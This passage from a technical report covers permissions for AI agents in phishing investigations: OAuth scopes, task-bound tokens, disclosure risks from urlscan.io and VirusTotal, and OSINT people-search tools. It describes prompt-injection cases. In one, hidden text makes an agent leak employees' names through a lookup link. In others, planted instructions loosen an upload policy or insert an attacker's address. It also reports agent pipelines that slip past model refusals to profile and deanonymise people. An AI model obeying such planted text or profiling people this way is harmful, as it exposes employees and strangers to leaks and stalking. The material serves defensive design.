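The next table applies the same approach to the eight-step phishing investigation. The names that begin with `mcp:` are real misp-workbench scopes, and the others are illustrative.

| Step | Narrowest scope | Common over-grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the reported email | `mail.reported.read` | Read every mailbox |
| 2. Extract links and attachments | None, since ordinary code can process the email already retrieved | A tool that opens local files or runs commands |
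| 3. Look up their reputation | `mcp:search_attributes` for the organisation's own database, `reputation.lookup` for an outside service | `mcp:enrich_indicator`, with every module enabled |
| 4. Submit an unknown file for analysis | `analysis.submit.private` | One key for lookups and uploads, including public uploads |
| 5. Query sign-in logs | `signin.basic.read` | Read all logs |
| 6. Look up who registered the domain | `domain.registration.read` | Every tool in every product the organisation has bought |
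| 7. Write a case note | `case.note.create` | Edit or delete any case |
| 8. Close the alert or propose a block | `alert.status.write`, `block.propose` | Manage all alerts and carry out blocks |

Developers are tempted to grant overly broad scopes because they can set them up once and never see the agent fail for lack of access. Narrow scopes take more work to set up, and some services do not offer them, but they would stop a misled agent from deleting a case, searching the finance director's mailbox or blocking a supplier.

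They would not prevent the hidden-text attack described earlier. The agent would read the employees' names with `signin.basic.read` and send them out in a link with `reputation.lookup`. Both are among the narrowest scopes in the table, and the investigation needs both.

### Read-only access and the Cloudflare token

Administrators often treat read-only access as safe, and most scopes in the phishing case permit only reading. A token on one Cloudflare customer's account is a useful test of that assumption. In *Cloudflare's "Ask AI" created an API token with read access*, frr1491 describes finding an unfamiliar token while reviewing the account's tokens in 2026. Cloudflare's AI assistant had created it three weeks earlier, after the customer used its "Ask AI" feature.

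The token carried more than 160 permissions across all the customer's accounts, websites and users, and it had no expiry date. Every permission was read-only, so a thief could not have used the token to redirect a website or change a firewall rule. But the permissions covered logs, billing, personal data and the configuration of the systems that control who can sign in, and the customer describes a leak of such a token as "total reconnaissance".

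This is one customer's account, though it quotes the token's summary page in detail. Some of the permissions are probably less serious than they sound, because Cloudflare does not normally display a stored secret or an API token again after its creation. Permission to read those entries should therefore reveal their names and settings but not their values. Even so, the token's access to logs and personal data is enough to support the customer's complaint. An assistant answering one question needs access to the relevant settings for the length of a conversation, but this token could read almost everything indefinitely.

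Read-only access prevents direct changes but does not keep information confidential. It can also lead to write access if the data being read contains a working password or token, as logs sometimes do.

Consent screens can help only if people use them to refuse access. Cloudflare now lets applications mark some OAuth scopes as optional, and users can decline these on the consent screen. But they are selected by default, so a user who clicks straight through grants them all. The screen also offers a "Read Only" template, which is quick to choose but does not protect against the kind of exposure this customer found.

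### What a scope leaves out

A scope normally names a type of action. `signin.basic.read` permits a query of the sign-in logs but does not record which case the query belongs to. The agent can use it to look up the forty people who received a phishing email, or to check an employee's working hours for a curious manager. This puts the people in the logs at risk. *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines a "data subject" as a person whom the data describes but who neither owns the resource nor takes part in the authorization. Most of the people whose records an agent reads in an investigation fit this definition.

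Scopes also don't restrict the order in which an agent makes its requests. A token that permits both reputation lookups and log queries allows a lookup after a log query, which is much riskier because the agent could leak what it read in the logs. An organisation could issue one token for lookups and another for log queries, but other software would then have to determine when the first stage is over.

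Surapani and colleagues explain the gap by separating two records that a sound decision would need. The first, which OAuth handles only in part, shows who passed authority to whom, from the user to the agent to any sub-agent. The second, which OAuth does not handle at all, shows where each piece of information came from and where it may go.

### Adding the task to the token

RFC 9396, an OAuth standard from 2023 called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe the access it wants in a structured form. For example, a client could ask to read the sign-in records of forty named accounts for two days in connection with one case, instead of requesting `signin.basic.read`. The user can approve that specific request, and the log store can refuse anything outside it. Each service's developers have to define the fields it accepts and write the code that enforces them.

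But the client must know these details when it asks, so an agent that discovers a forty-first recipient needs a new approval. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that for a task with many calls, this amounts to asking the user to confirm every step, and that users respond by turning on automatic approval.

*OAuth Mission*, an IETF internet-draft from July 2026, would require approval once per task. The client submits a description of the goal, the target resources and any constraints. The authorization server turns this into RFC 9396 authorization details, a person approves them, and every token for the task carries them. A phishing case could have its own mission, which would identify the case and its targets, as ordinary scopes do not. Following evidence beyond the approved targets would still require another approval. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained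 to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary scopes but proposes matching them to the meaning of the agent's task. This is easier to add to existing services, but it cannot express a limit for which no scope exists.

RFC 8693, a separate standard from 2020, supports delegation by letting a program exchange one token for another at an authorization server. The new token can identify both the user and the program acting for them, and it can be valid for a different service with fewer scopes. This gives a tool server a proper alternative to forwarding the token it received. An agent that hands the sign-in query to a sub-agent can also use the exchange to give the sub-agent a token that works only for the log store.

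Exchanging a token does not guarantee narrower access, because the authorization server's policy determines what the new token permits. Long delegation chains are a further problem because RFC 8693 tokens can list earlier participants, but services are supposed to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. WorkOS considers delegation workable for a single agent acting for a user, but an open question for chains of several agents.

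### Permissions derived from the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, the system mentioned earlier that derives permissions from the wording of a task. It checks the arguments of each call as well as the type of action. In their main example, a user tells an agent to check a credit card balance at Citi and, if it exceeds $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from an account at Chase. Ordinary OAuth would let the agent make transfers from the Chase account, while PAuth permits only that payment.

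The user first signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the calls that the bank should expect, with a formula for each argument. Chase expects a payment to Citi of one quarter of the Citi balance, only if that balance is above $1,000. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a digitally signed figure of $1,200. The agent passes this to Chase, which calculates $300 and compares it with the requested payment. If the agent asks to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user for explicit approval.

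The translation is the only step that uses a language model. That model receives the task and the tool descriptions but not the emails or web pages the agent reads later, so text planted there cannot change what Chase expects. But the tool descriptions come from every connected server, and a hostile supplier might try to plant instructions in a description.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing a recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without further approval. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to another document, so PAuth asked the user to approve the affected calls. After the researchers rewrote the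 vague tasks to include every necessary detail, all 100 ran without further approval.

Most investigations resemble those 29 tasks. PAuth would work well for a request such as "Look up the three links in this email", and it should reject the link with the employees' names because the mail server never supplied it. For "Find out whether anyone else was affected", the log store could calculate almost nothing in advance, so an analyst would get a series of approval requests when the agent's freedom to follow evidence is most useful.

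PAuth also assumes that the user reads every task carefully before signing it, and an attacker could exploit this. To avoid approval requests, the agent may fill in missing details and return the revised text for the user's signature. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the agent copies an email address from a file into the task and highlights it. If an attacker wrote the file, the task now contains the attacker's address, and once the user signs, every server will treat a message to that address as authorised. The 634 test calls all departed from a legitimate task, so the results do not show how often users would notice a manipulated task.

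Under PAuth, each participating server receives the text of the task, which gives investigators a further reason for caution. A payment instruction probably reveals little to a bank, but an investigation task could reveal to an outside reputation service that a company suspects a particular executive's account has been compromised. PAuth therefore suits an organisation's own mail and log servers better than the outside services an investigation agent consults.

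### NIST's work on agent identity

No official US guide yet settles which of these approaches an organisation should adopt. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes much of the guidance on computer security, began to address the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks, among other things, whether an agent should have a fixed identity or one that changes with the task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

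In August, NIST published a post that used the comments to describe weak identity practices in agent systems. NIST noted that many of the problems had existed in identity management for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which organisations can use now for agents as well as other software.

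NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is still planning the larger project. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the centre's earlier concept paper used "AI". The centre has released a summary of the comments and is accepting more on a rolling basis, but it has not yet published the draft project description. The Identiverse session description refers to a planned demonstration project, but the centre's page leaves open whether a demonstration is the best approach.

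## urlscan.io and VirusTotal: lookups that disclose evidence

In steps 3 and 4 of the phishing case, the agent sends a link outside the organisation for a reputation check, then perhaps a file for analysis. A scope can permit the agent to send this evidence without controlling who will see it. urlscan.io opens a submitted link and records what loads, and a visibility setting determines whether the result is confidential or open to anyone who searches for it. In 2022, before agents ran such playbooks, automated security tools with the wrong visibility setting published links from private email.

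### The 2022 leak

In February 2022, GitHub told some customers that an automated process had sent websites published from their private code repositories to urlscan.io, which exposed the repositories' names. The security firm Positive Security then looked for similar leaks, and its report *urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (2022) describes what anyone could find there without an account. The results included password-reset pages, contracts awaiting signature, shared documents, and invitations to court hearings on Zoom. Each result came with the full link, a screenshot and the page's source code.

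Many of these links work like passwords, because services that email reset links are designed on the assumption that only the recipient has the link. That assumption was false when a security tool published every link in incoming email.

To confirm that such tools were responsible, Positive Security emailed 23 people whose addresses had appeared in automated scans. Each email contained a unique link, so a scan of it would identify the mailbox. Nine of the 23 links turned up on urlscan.io as public scans, most of them immediately. The next day the firm emailed 24 more people, whose addresses came from leaked unsubscribe pages, and 12 of those links turned up too. The results show that an attacker could easily find mailboxes with the fault, but not how common it was among urlscan.io's customers, because every address tested had already leaked once. The attacker could then request a password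 reset for one of these mailboxes, wait for the victim's security tool to publish the link, and use it to take over the account.

### Three settings and one bad default

Many of the scans came from SOAR platforms, and three settings could affect a scan's visibility. A playbook's author could set visibility in the command that submitted the link, and an administrator could set it for the whole integration that connected the platform to urlscan.io. The urlscan.io account or team also had its own visibility setting.

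In the integration for XSOAR, a SOAR product from Palo Alto Networks, a new visibility argument for the command defaulted to "public" and overrode the visibility settings for both the integration and the account. Even if a customer had set both to "private", a playbook written before the argument existed would still have published every link it submitted.

The integration's developers fixed the fault on 1 May 2022, more than two months before Positive Security's test. Installations that were still leaking in July either had missed the update or had some other fault. One employer traced an employee's leaked work contract to a misconfigured playbook that was still in development.

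urlscan.io responded by contacting customers who submitted many public scans, making the default setting more prominent, and deleting results that matched the searches Positive Security had used. It also let the owner of a team account set a maximum visibility for every member. This was the strongest of the fixes, because it applies before publication and a faulty playbook cannot exceed it. Deletion comes too late for a password-reset link. Apple had already arranged for urlscan.io to delete scans of its websites, but Positive Security found that new ones still appeared for about ten minutes.

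*Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022), urlscan.io's guidance after the leak, explains the three visibility levels. Anyone can find a public scan. An unlisted scan is visible to customers of urlscan Pro, a paid platform for vetted researchers and companies, so it is not confidential. A private scan appears only in the searches of the person who submitted it and their active team. But anyone who knows a private scan's ID can open it, according to urlscan.io's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so an agent that copies the ID into a widely shared ticket may share the scan too.

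Since 4 May 2026, programs have needed a key or a signed-in user to retrieve full results (*urlscan API*, 2026). Public scans are still unsafe for secret links. Elastic's *URLScan.io connector*, documentation for a tool that connects agents and automated workflows to urlscan.io, notes that searches and screenshots work without a key. Search results include the scanned link, and if it is a password-reset link, an attacker can use it to reset the password.

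According to Cloudflare's 2024 documentation, its *URL Scanner* made reports public by default, as urlscan.io does. The sample response in the current version of the documentation is still marked "public".

### Looking up a file and uploading it

VirusTotal checks files and links with dozens of antivirus products and other scanners. In 2026 it introduced VTAI, a connection that AI agents can use through MCP or an ordinary web API. An agent can check a file with VTAI in two ways that differ greatly in what they disclose.

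An agent can check a file on VirusTotal by looking up its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, or by uploading the file. For a lookup, the agent's software can calculate the hash locally and send only that, and VirusTotal returns its existing report if it has one. VirusTotal shares standard uploads with the security community and its partners.

When a hash has no report, an agent that still has to reach a verdict may upload the file if it has a tool for doing so. VirusTotal's current rules for agents allow a submission only when the user explicitly asks for it. A missing report, an unfamiliar file or a suspicious indicator does not count as permission. Before sending the user's own documents, internal code, credentials or personal data, the agent should explain that VirusTotal will share them and ask for consent.

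These rules are instructions to the model. VirusTotal's submission tools add no confirmation step, so once the model calls one, only the permissions in the user's application can stop the submission. The server cannot check whether the user asked for the upload. VirusTotal also tells agents to treat the text of its reports as data, not instructions, which again depends on the model's compliance.

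Software does enforce some other limits. VirusTotal's servers apply quotas, and the hosted version cannot read files on the user's computer unless the agent's application sends them. VirusTotal also has separate OAuth permissions for files and for network indicators. The service uploads a file only if it doesn't already have a copy. This check avoids duplicates but doesn't protect confidentiality. For example, a company's unpublished contract is almost certainly unknown to VirusTotal, so the check won't prevent its upload.

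Instructions can also change completely while the tools stay much the same. VirusTotal's *VTAI*, an earlier set of instructions for the service, told agents to upload any new sample they found, along with whatever they knew about it. An earlier technical description, *VTAI Core API*, included a public leaderboard of the agents that contributed the most new files. A developer who saved the old instructions could still be running an agent that follows them.

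An upload policy written in code is harder for an attacker to change. *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop*, an April 2026 post on VirusTotal's blog, presents two community plugins that work this way. One, for an agent called Hermes, never uploads text or scripts automatically and blocks files whose names suggest passwords or keys, but it submits compiled programs automatically, which would be a poor default for a company that develops its own software. The other, VT-sentinel, normally asks for consent before uploading PDFs and Office documents. However, it also offers the agent a tool called `vt_sentinel_configure`. Unless a developer withholds that tool or restricts what it can change, a planted instruction might lead the model to loosen the policy.

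### What a quota can contain

VTAI allows 60 queries a minute and 1,000 a day. An agent running at full speed would use up the daily allowance in about 17 minutes and then could not run another lookup until midnight UTC. If each reported email needs five lookups, the allowance covers 200 emails a day.

The quota limits runaway loops and bulk data collection, but it can also stop legitimate work. Every lookup counts, including repeats and those that find nothing, and all of an account's OAuth connections share the same quota. An attacker could therefore use it up by sending an email with hundreds of links, leaving the agent unable to check later links. An organisation can reduce this risk by reusing saved results and limiting lookups per case.

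Uploads have a separate limit of 20 a minute and 500 a day, so an agent that has used up its query allowance can still upload files. The hosted service accepts files of up to 24 megabytes, so a misled agent could disclose up to 12 gigabytes a day, all within 25 minutes. Even a far lower limit would not prevent serious harm, because the agent can leak a confidential contract with a single upload.

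A rate limit becomes a useful permission when an organisation sets it for its own task. VirusTotal has to set one allowance for all free users, but a company can limit its phishing agent to 30 lookups per case and no uploads. The company must also prevent the agent from registering extra accounts to avoid the limit. VirusTotal forbids this, but the company can enforce the rule itself by blocking the agent's access to registration.

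### Passive, active and disclosing requests

Administrators often call all these requests "enrichment", meaning that they add outside information to a case. For permissions, it helps to divide them by effect. A passive lookup reads an existing record. Active contact makes a computer connect to systems the suspect controls. Disclosure gives evidence to a third party. A single request can do more than one of these.

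| Request | Contact with the suspect's systems | Who receives the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a hash on VirusTotal | None | VirusTotal receives the hash |
| Search earlier scans on urlscan.io | None | urlscan.io receives the search terms |
| Scan a link privately on urlscan.io | Yes | urlscan.io, the user's team and anyone with the scan's ID |
| Scan a link publicly on urlscan.io | Yes | Anyone |
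| Upload a file to standard VirusTotal | Possible, when VirusTotal runs the file | VirusTotal, its community and partners |
| Use VirusTotal's Private Scanning | Possible, if the analysis has internet access | VirusTotal and the user's organisation |

In the hidden-text attack described earlier, the agent submits a link containing employees' names. Searching for an existing report discloses the names only to the reputation service, while a scan also sends them to the attacker's server. If the scan is public, the attacker can find the names through an ordinary search and doesn't need a server. The link can then point to any website that urlscan.io will scan, so blocking the attacker's domain would not prevent the disclosure.

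A private scan hides the result from other users, but the website's owner can still see the visit. Phishing links often contain a code unique to one recipient, so the visit can reveal whose email somebody is examining.

An upload can alert an attacker too. Mertens (2021), in *Spotting the Red Team on VirusTotal!*, advises investigators to search for a file's hash instead of uploading the file, because attackers monitor the service for their own malware. Bakker explains in *OPSEC for Blue Teams* that attackers know the hashes of the files they send, so they can look these up regularly and wait for a report to appear. If an attacker made a slightly different file for each target, the attacker would also learn which target had found it. According to VirusTotal's *Reports*, business customers can see the date and country of each submission, which narrows down the source further.

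Passive lookups reveal less, but the service's other customers can still see traces of them. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes how customers can view "lookup and submission activity" for files related to one they are examining. An attacker with that access might notice a rise in lookups even if nobody uploaded anything. The search terms can also be sensitive, especially when an agent looks up a person instead of a domain.

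Some requests that look passive can reach the attacker's systems. To find a domain's current internet address, for example, a computer may query a name server that the attacker runs. Bakker describes a domain that only the attacker's malware should contact, where a query from a security company's network would stand out. Bakker recommends passive DNS, a stored history of earlier answers, because searching it sends nothing to the attacker's server. These precautions matter most in a targeted attack, because the sender of a mass phishing campaign expects security companies to inspect the links and learns little from one more visit.

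### Permissions for outside lookups

A safer design starts with separate tools for reading and submitting. VirusTotal's hosted service lists eleven tools. Six retrieve reports or the results of earlier submissions, and five submit files or links or request a fresh analysis of a domain or IP address. A developer can give the model only the six retrieval tools. The agent can then still do almost all of step 3 of the phishing case, but it can't respond to an unknown hash by uploading the file.

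Hiding the upload tool does not help if the agent can also run commands and read the credential, because it can then send the upload request itself. A firewall that blocks traffic by destination may not stop this, since lookups and uploads can go to the same address. The credential therefore belongs in a small separate program that accepts only approved requests. *How to configure the VirusTotal pre-check* describes a malware-analysis project that takes this approach. The project's VirusTotal client has one function, which looks up a hash, and no code for uploading files.

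For link scans, the program should combine visibility settings by choosing the most restrictive one. If private is 0, unlisted is 1 and public is 2, then:

visibility = min(command, integration, account maximum)

In the XSOAR case, the command's default was 2. With the integration and account both set to 0, this rule would have produced min(2, 0, 0) = 0, a private scan. A missing value should also count as 0, so a newly added argument cannot publish anything until someone chooses a higher setting.

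The agent must not be able to raise or bypass the maximum visibility set for scans. urlscan.io has a team-wide setting that limits how visible new scans can be. The team owner can change this setting, so the agent should not use the owner's account. *Update Result Visibility*, a page in urlscan.io's API reference, describes a request that lets urlscan Pro customers make an existing scan public. The request requires a key with the `readwrite` scope, which *Generic*, another page in the reference, lists even for checking the remaining quota. An organisation should test whether its team maximum blocks such changes, and should leave the request out of the agent's tools either way. It should also leave out the `overrideSafety` option that Elastic documents, which turns off urlscan.io's automatic protection for links that appear to contain personal data.

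When scans are private by default, other defenders cannot learn from the phishing pages they capture, so urlscan.io encourages public or unlisted scans where possible. Free access can also depend on sharing. Swimlane's *VirusTotal Analysis*, documentation for a SOAR integration, notes that businesses may not use VirusTotal's older public API in workflows that contribute no new files. VirusTotal's private service costs money and omits antivirus verdicts, but it still runs the file and analyses its behaviour. It normally deletes the file and report after 24 hours.

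An organisation can recover much of the benefit of sharing by deciding separately, at the end of the case, whether to publish. For the phishing email, the agent would first search existing records for the links and the attachment's hash. If those searches found nothing, the separate program could scan the links privately and send the attachment to a private analysis service, provided the organisation accepted the disclosure to that service and the possible contact with the attacker. An analyst could then remove details that identify the recipient and share the malicious link or file with other defenders. The agent could recommend publication but would have no tool for publishing.

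## People searches with open-source tools: when read access does the harm

A phishing investigation can shift from examining a domain to searching for a person. The email or the domain's registration record may contain a name, a personal address or a username, which an agent with the right tools can look up. These lookups are read-only, but they can harm the person being searched for, who may be a suspect, a victim or a stranger with the same username.

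### What OpenOSINT can look up

OpenOSINT, maintained by Tommaso Bertocchi, is a free agent for investigations of this kind. A user names a target in plain language, and a language model chooses the tools and calls them in turn. Other agents can use the same tools through MCP. Version 2.36.1, released in October 2026, has 21 tools. About half examine internet infrastructure, such as domain registrations and IP addresses, and most of the others can search for a person.

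The email tool lists websites where an address has an account. The username tool checks more than 400 platforms, and the phone tool returns a number's country and carrier. The breach tool searches Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked accounts, for data leaks that included an address. A "footprint" tool runs up to three Google searches on a full name.

The model can use the result of one search to start another. In an example from the documentation for version 2.29, a user gives OpenOSINT one email address. The email tool finds accounts at Spotify, WordPress, Gravatar and Office 365, and the breach tool finds the address in two leaks. The model then searches for a username from the email results and finds accounts on GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. The GitHub tool can extract email addresses from published code, so the model could repeat the sequence with an address the user never mentioned.

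### Limits in the code and limits in the disclaimer

In June 2026, OpenOSINT's documentation described no cap on tool calls and no restricted mode. Its disclaimer allowed only legal and authorised use and made users responsible for complying. By October, the developers had added several limits to the code.

The most effective of these is a passive mode, on by default, that hides five tools from the model, including the email, username and phone tools. The software also stops after 15 tool calls per request. It disables breach lookups when other computers can reach the web interface, unless it is set to trust a proxy that relays the requests.

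The cap is weaker than it looks because every new message from the user resets it. It also doesn't apply to most calls from an outside agent that uses the tools through MCP. If a model requests a hidden tool, it receives a message explaining how to enable the tool. An agent that can run commands on the same computer might follow those instructions.

Passive mode is designed to help an investigator search unnoticed, not to protect the target. OpenOSINT defines a passive tool as one that sends no request from the user's machine to the target's own systems, apart from ordinary domain lookups. The email tool is off because it tries the sign-up and password-reset pages of many websites, which may alert the account's owner. Breach lookups, GitHub searches and the footprint tool stay on.

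No documented limit depends on who the target is or why the user wants the information. Only the disclaimer covers that.

An organisation could avoid most of the problem by using a service that handles only domains and IP addresses, which is all that step 6 of the phishing case needs. The hosted version of OpenOSINT worked this way in June and excluded people searches and leaked data. But by version 2.29, OpenOSINT was advertising another hosted tool that took an email address and returned linked social accounts and breaches. An organisation that relies on a supplier's exclusions has to recheck them at each update.

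A second package, *osint-mcp*, classes username searches and breach lookups as passive, so they run automatically. According to its description on Socket, the package has 26 tools and does "passive recon only" unless someone calls a port-scanning or secret-scanning tool. Yet its username search uses Sherlock, which OpenOSINT turns off by default because it sends requests to hundreds of websites. Another tool in the package builds profiles from more than 3,000 sites.

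Even the promise about scanning depends on the model. According to the description that Socket reproduces, a scan runs when "you or your agent" calls it, and the server's instructions tell the agent to ask the user first. The description also forbids investigating people without consent or legal authority, yet one of its example requests is to find every social media account under a given username.

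### What a search yields

Pseudonyms have protected people online mainly because identifying someone took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection an agent removes. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and handles, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than people who need anonymity.

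The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them.

Agents can identify more people when they have a prepared collection of profiles. Lermen and colleagues gave their software 987 LinkedIn profiles to match against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checking the most likely candidates. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, the software matched 45% of the profiles, while an older statistical method matched 0.1%. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a GPT-4.1 agent try to identify who wrote 1,000 news articles. The agent's list of 20 candidates included the true author in 1.2% of cases when it used web search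 and the model's own knowledge, and in 78.1% when it had a database of authors and their earlier articles. An administrator should therefore guard access to a stored collection of profiles more closely than access to a search engine, although both are read-only.

When an investigator already has a name, an agent can find many more facts about the person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built IcebergExplorer, an agent that starts with a name and an employer or university. It searches, reads what it finds, and uses new facts to plan further searches. They tested it on 30 computer science researchers who had consented. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person for less than $3, and 93% were accurate. Human experts found 15 facts per person, all accurate, in slightly less time.

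Researchers leave unusually full public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

### The wrong person

An error rate of 8% is tolerable in a background summary, but it is dangerous when an investigator is deciding whom to accuse. The risk also grows when the agent looks for an account that may not exist. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula for precision, the share of the agent's answers that are correct:

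precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of searches for which a true match exists. TPR is the share of those searches in which the agent finds the match, and FMR is the share in which it picks someone else. FPIR is the share of searches with no true match in which the agent names somebody.

Suppose an agent names the right person in 50% of searches that have a true match (TPR), names the wrong person in 2% of them (FMR), and names someone in 5% of searches that have no match (FPIR). If every search has a true match, 96% of the agent's answers are correct. If one search in ten has a true match, 52% are correct, and almost half of the people the agent names have nothing to do with the case. A user can demand more confidence before accepting an answer. Lermen and colleagues estimated that with a strict enough threshold, 90% of answers would be right even if one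 search in 10,000 had a match, but the agent would find only about 9% of the true matches.

If the agent attaches the wrong username to a suspect, every later search that builds on it collects information about someone who has nothing to do with the case.

### Why refusals offer little protection

Chen and colleagues tested whether models refuse requests for a stranger's profile. They gave several models the same 30 names with and without web search. The table shows the four models they tested directly in both conditions.

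| Model | Refusals without search | Refusals with search | Facts per person without search | Facts per person with search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.1 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 3.7 | 7.6 | 71% |

None of the four models produced an accurate fact without search. Once they could search, all of them stopped refusing, but only GPT-4o became reliable. The study counted every run in which a model declined to answer as a refusal, so some of the earlier refusals may have been due more to a lack of information than to concern for privacy. All four models were old by late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

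Refusals also depended on how the software presented the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests in its own "deep research" mode, but only one in 30 when it ran inside IcebergExplorer, which divides the work into small steps. Chen and colleagues then added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks and tested it on four models at four stages of the process. The instruction had no effect in 15 of the 16 combinations and blocked about 7% of attempts in the other.

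A similar instruction worked much better for Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave models pairs of invented tables, one anonymised, with exactly one person in both. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-5. A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7% and zero. It reduced performance only modestly on these routine tasks, but when the user asked for a named person's record, Claude's success at the assigned task fell from 99% to 45%.

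The two results probably differ because of how much of the task each model was given. In the tests by Ko and colleagues, one model had both tables and the user's question. IcebergExplorer asked its model at each step to score a search result or extract some text, which is ordinary work. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block deanonymization, because it too consists of ordinary tasks (summarising, searching and ranking). A privacy instruction is still worth including for cases where the model is given the whole task, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

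### Harm from combining harmless facts

An agent can do harm by combining public posts, as one volunteer's profile shows. Chen and colleagues' agent started from the volunteer's homepage and found a public account about hobbies. Its posts included cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, regular weekends in a second city, and meals at expensive restaurants in both. From these posts, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey and the location of the family home, and estimated the volunteer's wealth. No single post had disclosed any of this information, and the volunteer confirmed that all of it was accurate.

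This is the aggregation problem that Surapani and colleagues list as unsolved. When each call is checked separately, nothing justifies blocking a request for a public restaurant post, and the combined profile exists only in the model's context and the final report. The problem is more serious for people searches than for most other lookups because the profile can help someone stalk or defraud the target.

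As with the sign-in logs, the calls do not show what a search is for. Some volunteers used their profiles to get websites to delete information about them, but a stalker could have run the same searches.

### Rules for human investigators

Existing rules limit why investigators may collect personal data and how much they may accumulate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public information about people as well as private records. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes (purpose limitation), to limit it to what is needed for those purposes (data minimisation), and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

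The GDPR's definition of personal data includes information about anyone who can be identified indirectly, so Chen and colleagues understate the law's reach when they criticise it for tying protection to explicit identifiers. Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive categories such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection can cover information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. Article 9 exempts information that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the exception is hard to apply to a trait an agent inferred from twenty unrelated posts.

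In the UK, the Home Office's code of practice on covert surveillance governs police and other public authorities. Under the code, officers usually do not need authorisation to make a simple search for a name or take a first look at a website. They should consider seeking it before repeatedly viewing someone's profile or systematically collecting information about them. The code also covers searches that a third party or a search tool performs for the authority, so officers cannot avoid the rule by delegating the work to software.

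The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley first released the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations in 2020 as guidance for people who investigate international crimes and human rights abuses. The protocol tells them to plan an investigation before collecting material, and to collect only what is necessary for, and proportionate to, a purpose they can state.

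These rules have different legal force and cover different investigators, but under all of them, whether a search is acceptable depends on its purpose or on what the investigator has already collected.

### Binding access to a case

An organisation can turn these principles into restrictions that software enforces. The table compares five such restrictions with the nearest feature that OpenOSINT documented in October 2026.

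| Restriction | What the software enforces | Nearest OpenOSINT feature |
|---|---|---|
| Named case and target | Each query uses an identifier approved for that case | None documented |
| Query budget | A total per person, across all sessions and agents | 15 calls per message, for its own agent |
| Excluded categories | Removal of sensitive information the case does not need | None documented |
| Redacted results | The model receives only the fields or answer it needs | Domain lookups through one tool omit owners' contact details |
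| Expiry | Access ends and saved results are deleted when the case closes | None documented; command-line reports and chat histories save automatically |

Suppose the domain in the phishing email was registered with a contractor's email address, and an analyst wants to know whether the contractor was involved. The analyst opens a case and approves two identifiers for the agent to look up, the domain and the address. If the agent finds a username that might belong to the contractor, it presents the username with the evidence for the connection, and the analyst decides whether the agent may search for it. This step limits the size of the profile and lets the analyst catch a mistaken match before it leads to more searches.

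A budget needs to cover more than the number of calls. In the volunteer study by Chen and colleagues, the agent's 68 facts per person came from an average of fewer than nine web addresses, so even a strict cap on pages might allow a detailed profile. The software could also limit how many facts the agent may keep about one person. This limit should apply to the person rather than to each identifier, because otherwise the agent could keep more facts every time it found another username.

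Redaction works particularly well for breach lookups. The full result lists every breached website where someone had an account, and a dating or health site on that list could reveal something private. To decide whether the contractor's account might have been hijacked, the analyst only needs to know whether a leak exposed a password. Ordinary code can request the full record and pass the model only a yes or no.

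Excluding sensitive categories is harder, because a filter can remove a post about an illness but the agent may still infer the illness from a series of harmless locations. Filtering the final report too would catch explicit conclusions, but not every hint. A narrow question in the case file offers better protection, because an agent asked only who controls a domain has little reason to collect locations.

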